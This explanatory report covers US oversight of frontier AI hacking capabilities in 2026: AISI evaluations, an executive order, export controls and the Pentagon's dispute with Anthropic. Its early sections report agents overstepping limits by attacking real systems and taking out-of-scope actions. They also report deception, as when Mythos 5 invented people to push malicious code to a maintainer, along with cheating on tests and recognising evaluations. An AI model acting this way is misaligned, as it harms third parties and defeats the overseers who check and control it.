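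Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This point seems more important for most organisations, which have neither Zero Energy's controls nor a round-the-clock security team.

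### Attacks that nobody asked for

A model may also attack something its user never told it to attack. Testers learned this in the summer of 2026, when several of their experiments reached real systems.

In July, AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation and into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations. In the Anthropic case, a misconfiguration had left a testing environment supplied by the security firm Irregular connected to the open internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises both incidents.

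AISI reported an incident of its own in unusual detail. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in one of its cyber evaluations took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

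AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, points out that nobody had told them what they could and could not do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

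The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model, compared with one in the other 79 runs. These rates are unreliable predictors of future behaviour because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

In September, AISI reported a test of similar behaviour in a simulation with no access to real systems. GPT-6 Astra, with its filters against hacking switched off, completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.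 After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked others.

OpenAI's own test had ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because the two organisations put the models in different situations and a model may behave well in one and badly in another. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

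The 29.2% figure is how often GPT-6 Astra attacked in AISI's simulation with its filters off, not an estimate of how often it would attack in ordinary use. OpenAI designed the model's standard safeguards to block such attacks. The model may also have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently as a result, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test. But the test shows that the behaviour is possible and that clearer instructions do not entirely prevent it. AISI's conclusion that it could happen again outside a simulation seems fair, since testers had already seen much the same thing on the real internet.

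Testers have tightened their procedures since July. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that the intended solution works. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats unauthorized action by the model as a risk to control during development as well as at release.

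AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. AISI still misconfigured the network, but this time the mistake gave the models an easier start rather than a way out of the network. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may miss what a model could do with online tools.

### What a test can miss

A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers allowed it too few tokens. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost only $168. With the one-million-token budget that CAISI set for its hacking challenges, the same model would almost certainly have failed. AISI has found that raising the limit changes models' measured capability and even how fast frontier models appear to improve. Choosing a budget therefore involves guessing how much an attacker would spend.

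Test results also depend on the tools, budget and human help a model is given. CAISI tends to report lower scores on a well-known programming test than other evaluators do, which it attributes to differences in instructions, agent software and budget. AISI said that better software around the model, more money or a human guide could each improve on its Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A developer or customer may make such improvements months after release, so the agreements' provision for later testing is at least as valuable as the early access.

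Scores can also overstate a model's skill. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut through a badly built test may not have the skill the test was meant to measure. But a shortcut could also be useful to a criminal, so testers have to read the records of what the model did before they can interpret a success.

Models may also recognise a test. In an AISI experiment published in April, an agent inside a sealed environment worked out the organisation's name and inferred the identity of a person running it. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what it writes there. These problems all make it less convincing when a test finds no dangerous capability. They matter much less when a test does find one, because a working exploit proves that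 the model can produce it at least once.

A test score also doesn't identify flaws to fix. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and The Last Ones uses a fictional company. Even a test on real software, like Anthropic's, reveals only the flaws the model finds within the testers' budget. Someone who later ran the same model for longer, or on a different program, would find others.

These tests mostly give operators a sense of urgency. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It advised them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take offline old systems they cannot patch or monitor. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

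## What did the June 2026 executive order add, and what is known of its framework?

Executive Order 14409 created a classified threshold for the hacking ability of AI models, put the NSA in charge of it, and invited developers to show the government their strongest models early. It gave no agency the power to demand a model or to stop its release. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The White House finished the framework for carrying it out at the start of August but had not published it by mid-October, so most of what outsiders know comes from the order itself.

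### The benchmark and the designation

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government early access, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and limit how officials use the model. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model next.

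The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. In the White House's published text, this rule follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it is not quite clear whether it also covers applying the threshold to a particular model, though most readers assume it does. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this lets one official both set the standard and decide who meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

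Designation puts no duty on the developer. It identifies models to which the government would like early access, and models that CISA should, where appropriate, help agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain for their own defence.

The NSA faces the same choices as other testers. If it based its threshold on a task like AISI's Zero Energy, whether a model was covered could depend on how many tokens the NSA allowed it to use.

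### Thirty days before what?

The order provides for government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports describe this period as 30 days before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, carried an Associated Press story about vetting for up to a month before models reach the public. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, correctly describes the access as a government preview before any other trusted partner gets the model.

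The difference matters for models like Claude Mythos Preview, which went to partners in April but not to the public. If the framework had existed and Anthropic had joined, the government's access could have begun on 8 March, 30 days before the announcement. Under the common misreading, there would have been no public release date to count back from.

The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get a model a day after the partners or many months later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer just a week. The order also has no provision for a review that is unfinished on the last day. If a developer skipped the partner stage, it would presumably give access before its public launch, and the two readings would then have the same result.

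### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models.

A Just Security essay points out that the law already imposed much the same limit, because the order invokes no statute that could support a licensing system. Section 3(c) may have mattered more as reassurance to the industry. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and warned that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation, Fortune reported.

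The clause also applies only to section 3. It does not restrict powers that agencies hold under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

### From the May draft to the signed order

Early plans went further than the final order. In early May, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials preferred a system close to the one in the final order, in which the government would see models first but could not block their release.

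Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he postponed the signing about three hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the draft "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026), and CyberScoop reported his concern about competition with China. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay to pushback from industry figures, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The draft was already voluntary, and Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop even an order so deferential to the industry.

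| | May draft, as reported | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Counted back from | The model's release | Release to other trusted partners |
| In charge | Treasury, supported by the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA director deciding what is covered |
| Early access for infrastructure operators | Developers should provide it | Developers and government choose trusted partners together |

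Accounts of the draft differ on whether 90 days was a minimum or a maximum. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least 90 days", while Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gives "up to 90 days". Gizmodo's version is probably more accurate, because it had obtained the document.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may also be smaller than it looks. If a developer gave a model to the government for 30 days and then to trusted partners for 60 before general release, the government would first see it 90 days before the public did, as under the draft. This comparison holds only if the draft counted back from general release. Reporters blurred that point in covering the signed order and may have done the same with the draft. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) concluded that the signed order kept the core of the draft, including classified government review.

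### The NSA moves to the centre

The order does not mention CAISI, even though the center had announced three new testing agreements four weeks earlier. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmark and the framework. But Commerce is not among the officials the NSA director consults on the determination. CAISI's agreements with developers continue separately, so a company could have the same model tested under both arrangements.

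There are good reasons to involve the NSA, which knows how foreign governments attack networks and can compare a model's abilities with methods that civilian testers may never see. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had argued in May that it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted Commerce to have a role.

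Some Republicans agreed with him about Commerce. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) supports the NSA's work but asks that CAISI continue alongside it and publish where possible. Budd argued that open results help outside researchers and have warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. CAISI did publish its assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so the reported instruction either allowed exceptions or took full effect later.

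The NSA also has its own interest in these models because it collects foreign intelligence, and a model that finds software flaws can help it break into systems as well as defend them. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

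Kosiba may have meant several kinds of access, from an ordinary customer account to a copy running on government machines. The order requires the framework to limit how the government may use models shared under it, but doesn't specify those limits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use an unreleased model for its own operations during the 30 days.

### A finished framework that nobody outside can read

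The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and that companies would meet officials on 4 August to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

The benchmark and the threshold are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified, but the White House withheld it. An official told Axios that the document would not necessarily become public just because it was unclassified. Only developers and researchers who needed the criteria would receive them, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report on the Axios story. The official also said that the administration was talking to many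 more companies than the three best-known ones.

The most important detail to emerge since then is that the policy would reportedly not cover open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy, and Defense One later reported that the White House had told developers the same thing.

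The case for exempting open-weight models is that they trail the best closed ones by several months, so the government will probably have already seen the same abilities in a closed model. Many of the strongest open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, which seem unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an early warning would be especially useful. Under the exemption, the government loses that warning even from American developers who might have agreed to take part.

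Officials have disclosed very little about how the framework works in practice. Kosiba did not name any participating company or confirm that one had provided an unreleased model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the document was still unreleased. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October and listed open questions, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI published results on new OpenAI models in September and December, so the framework has evidently not ended all such sharing.

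There is better evidence that companies and agencies are exchanging findings. On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the affected systems or connect the disclosures to reviews under the framework.

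### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, after AI agents broke into real systems over the summer, technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which their companies promise to police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have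 an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

The accord and the executive order address different dangers. The NSA's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. The accord's controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. A company could pass its audit with a model far above the NSA's threshold, provided the model stayed within its instructions.

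The White House's statement does not give the government access to any model or require auditors to publish their findings. The list of companies at the meeting also differs from CAISI's list of testing partners. Meta and Nvidia attended but have no announced agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft has an agreement but was not named as attending.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders he named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part. None of these officials comes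 from Commerce or CISA.

The NSA director still decides which models are covered, and the force has not taken over cyber testing. The force's most relevant task is to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), and to recommend improvements, including ones possible under existing legal powers. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force must also advise within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, on what role the government should play in overseeing AI.

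Clayton seems unlikely to recommend compulsory testing. He has rejected a pause in development and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But Democrats will control both houses of Congress by the time he reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. The same committees could ask the administration for the framework.

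### Secret tests and public criteria

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides, so that a developer can tell before training ends whether its model will be covered. She accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. Few critics want the NSA to publish its test questions. If it did, developers could train models on them, and foreign governments could learn which skills worry the agency most.

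She cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the government published limits such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of computing hardware. Companies could determine their obligations from those limits, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. A Harvard Law Review blog essay describes a similar plan for AI models, an export-control category for model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

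The comparison is imperfect because a company can count the bits in an encryption key before it sells anything, but can measure a model's hacking ability only once the model exists. The obvious substitute is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations. But De Mooy points out that a developer can stay just below such a limit, that more efficient methods make it less useful, and that later training can add dangerous skills with little extra computing. She would use a published number only to decide which models need a closer look.

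Two models solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI had predicted, and a threshold fixed in June could also have been out of date by winter. This pace is a better argument for keeping the threshold flexible than for keeping it secret, because the government can revise a published threshold too.

AISI's practice also weakens the case for withholding everything. AISI publishes the size and purpose of its simulated networks and how often each model gets through them, and its tests remain useful. The NSA could describe its threshold in similar terms without revealing the tasks. The need to protect the tests does not explain why the White House has withheld the framework, which is not classified. Large developers can apparently get the criteria privately, so the secrecy mostly affects smaller developers, customers and the public.

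### Choosing the trusted partners

A trusted partner gets a head start on defence and a commercial advantage over competitors that have to wait. According to De Mooy, the approved list included roughly 100 organisations in early August, and there were no published rules on eligibility.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical in which the government secretly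 approves one political party's national committee for early access and leaves out the other's.

No one has produced evidence that this kind of favouritism has happened under the framework. The NSA kept using Anthropic's models during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which suggests that a dispute with one part of the government need not exclude a company from all government work. Under the order, developers and officials also choose partners together. Without government involvement, a developer would choose alone, as Anthropic did when it launched Project Glasswing, and might favour its best customers over a rural hospital.

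Still, this is the weakest part of the case for secrecy. A rule that, say, water utilities above a certain size qualify would reveal nothing about the NSA's tests. Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. She also wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards, which she admits would take extra time and money. The centres would be independent of AI companies, but those she names already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be a less convincing check on the government.

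### What refusal would cost

The order has no penalty for a developer that stays out. If refusing has no other consequences, the company with the most dangerous model can decline to take part. The administration argues that it will get more through cooperation than compulsion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Newsday, but the framework was not finished until two months later.

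Other critics think companies that refuse would face serious consequences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order established involuntary preapproval in practice. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, more cautiously suggests that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation close to mandatory.

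In June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to the analysis firm RANE (2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the way officials approved models an "almost vibes-based system".

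These events show that the government could pressure developers before the framework existed. They are weaker evidence of how the process works now, because the framework may have replaced some improvised measures with agreed steps. No completed review or refusal is public.

De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons for a decision and be able to appeal it to another part of the government. Appealing a designation alone would achieve little, since designation has no legal effect. An appeal would matter much more if an agency used the NSA's assessment to justify restricting a model under another law.

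## Can the government hold back a model without a new law?

The government can, at least for a few weeks. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. The department lifted the controls before any court had decided whether they were lawful. Several other federal powers apply to AI developers, but Congress didn't write them with model releases in mind, and they mostly concern what the government buys or what people do with a model once they have it.

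### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with safeguards against hacking requests. It gave a much smaller group Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about both models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

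Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company, privately, that it needs a licence for something the published rules would otherwise allow. These letters usually restrict sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Anthropic letter was broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

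Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its own regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were doubtful. Commerce had previously dealt with a model's weights or source code, never the model itself, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not explain how a model fits the legal definition of controlled technology. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, which contradicts its 2009, 2011 and 2014 advisory opinions on remote access to software. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would give Commerce the power it seems to have assumed it already had. A rule about hostile intelligence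 services is also a weak basis for denying access to people with no apparent connection to them, such as a Canadian programmer.

The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. But according to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards to find zero-days and write working exploits. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

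Commerce relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The episode therefore lasted 18 days if counted to the end of the requirement, or 19 if counted to Fable 5's return. In return, Anthropic made commitments that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Other developers cannot learn from either statement how safe a model must be to avoid such an order.

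Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June while the controls were still in force. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The controls ended a week later, which probably left little for a judge to undo.

Courts usually strike down badly reasoned agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company challenging such a decision would generally have to show that Commerce had gone outside the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

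### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI began a restricted launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had previewed the models' abilities to officials and told them which partners were taking part. Mayer Brown, without naming the company, quotes it as calling the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. According to De Mooy, the restricted phase lasted two weeks.

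No legal order behind this request is publicly known. Commerce's letters covered only Anthropic's models, and the framework under the June executive order did not exist yet. OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree, because a competitor had just been forced to withdraw its best models. But it also had a chance to influence the process it would later have to follow, and nobody has produced evidence that officials threatened it.

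The informality had drawbacks even though OpenAI cooperated. De Mooy points out that the episode left unclear when a review starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when time runs out. In a formal order, the government would at least have named a legal power that OpenAI could dispute.

### Contracts, compelled supply and the supply-chain label

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had used other powers against Anthropic, for nearly the opposite purpose. It wanted to use Claude with fewer restrictions.

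The dispute began in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow its AI to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

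An agency could use the same power to support testing by refusing to buy models whose developers skip it. This would matter only to companies that want federal business, and they could still sell the model to anyone else. A company that objects can protest the award of a contract or sue over a breach, but courts give agencies wide freedom to choose their suppliers.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That law lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. It also lets the government collect information from industry, a power the Biden administration used in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests.

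The Act could therefore help officials learn about an unreleased model. It is poorly suited to keeping one off the market, because its main purpose is to get goods and services delivered. It also lets the President allocate them, and officials might try to stretch that power to give trusted partners access to a model first. A developer could then challenge the order in court as outside the Act. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) noted in Lawfare that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February, so none of this was tested.

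That day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Two formal letters arrived on 4 March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains that the letters invoked different statutes, which is why two courts have reached opposite results.

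Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first find that milder measures would not work, and must explain this to Congress. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the statute concerns covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company.

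The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 procurement law. A company excluded under it has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

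On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has petitioned for a rehearing, objecting that the majority read "manipulate" in the statute to mean arranging or controlling a product, whatever the motive, according to the summary in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

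On that reading, a supplier that builds limits into its product, including safeguards against hacking, could be a supply-chain risk. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin's ruling still allows, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur.

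The case remains open. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

Neither designation kept a model from the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five weeks after the letters, and Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA soon began using it despite the designations.

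### Consumer protection and criminal law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, is investigating AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. An investigation lets the agency demand documents but does not stop a company from releasing a model.

To do that, the FTC would need to show that a company's conduct was deceptive or unfair. A developer that exaggerated how well its safeguards work might be deceiving customers. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The agency can ask a federal judge for an injunction or issue its own order, which the company can appeal.

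The FTC has kept an AI system out of use before. In a 2023 settlement, it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. But Rite Aid had already used the technology in its stores for years. To block a model before launch, the agency would have to rely on a prediction of harm, and the likely victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customers.

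Criminal law usually applies later still. In section 4 of the June executive order, the White House told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally. The section lists the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. It doesn't create a new crime, since only Congress could do that.

Prosecutors would have to prove to a jury that the defendant acted with the intent the law requires. That would be much easier in a case against a criminal who points a model at a hospital's network than in one over the Hugging Face break-in, unless someone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack. A developer that only sells a capable model is even less likely to be guilty, and convicting one of its users would leave the model on sale.

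### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Whom it reaches | What officials can do | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A national security risk from a technology or its foreign users | Anyone who exports it or gives foreigners access | Require a licence | Mainly whether Commerce exceeded the statute or the Constitution |
| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Companies able to meet it | Compel priority supply or information | Whether the order fits the Act and the Constitution |
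| Supply-chain designation | A risk of sabotage or, under § 4713, manipulation | Government suppliers and subcontractors | Exclude them from covered purchases | The legal grounds, procedure and constitutional rights |
| Procurement terms | A government purchase | Companies that want the contract | Set conditions or buy elsewhere | Contract awards and breaches |
| FTC Act | Deceptive or unfair conduct | Most businesses | Investigate, order changes, seek an injunction | The evidence and the law |
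| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional unauthorized access or damage | The attacker and knowing accomplices | Prosecute | Guilt, at a full trial |

Export controls are the only government power that has taken a frontier model off the market. They also leave a developer the least time and the fewest grounds to object, because the Commerce Department can impose the requirement immediately and without a judge's permission.

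### How voluntary is the voluntary system?

The documented orders, Commerce's June letter and the Pentagon's March letters, were binding and cited statutes, but none required a developer to submit a model for testing. They therefore do not establish some critics' claim that federal testing is voluntary in name only. Hegseth's threats are also well documented, because the government did not dispute Anthropic's account of the February meeting, but they concerned weapons and surveillance rather than testing.

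The record shows that the government made a request about GPT-5.6 and OpenAI agreed. That OpenAI agreed out of fear, or that developers now share models for the same reason, is an inference. De Mooy writes only that companies were "likely" calculating that resistance would hurt them more than compliance. Just Security reports speculation that Commerce singled out Anthropic because of the company's quarrel with the Pentagon, but offers no proof.

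Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Commerce restricted the model anyway. Since early cooperation did not prevent the order, fear of a similar one is a weaker reason to join the testing framework than it first appears. Cooperation after the order did help, as Commerce cited it when lifting the controls.

"Voluntary in name only" is therefore too strong, but since June a developer that receives a polite request from the government has to consider what might happen if it refuses.

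### Borrowed powers in an emergency

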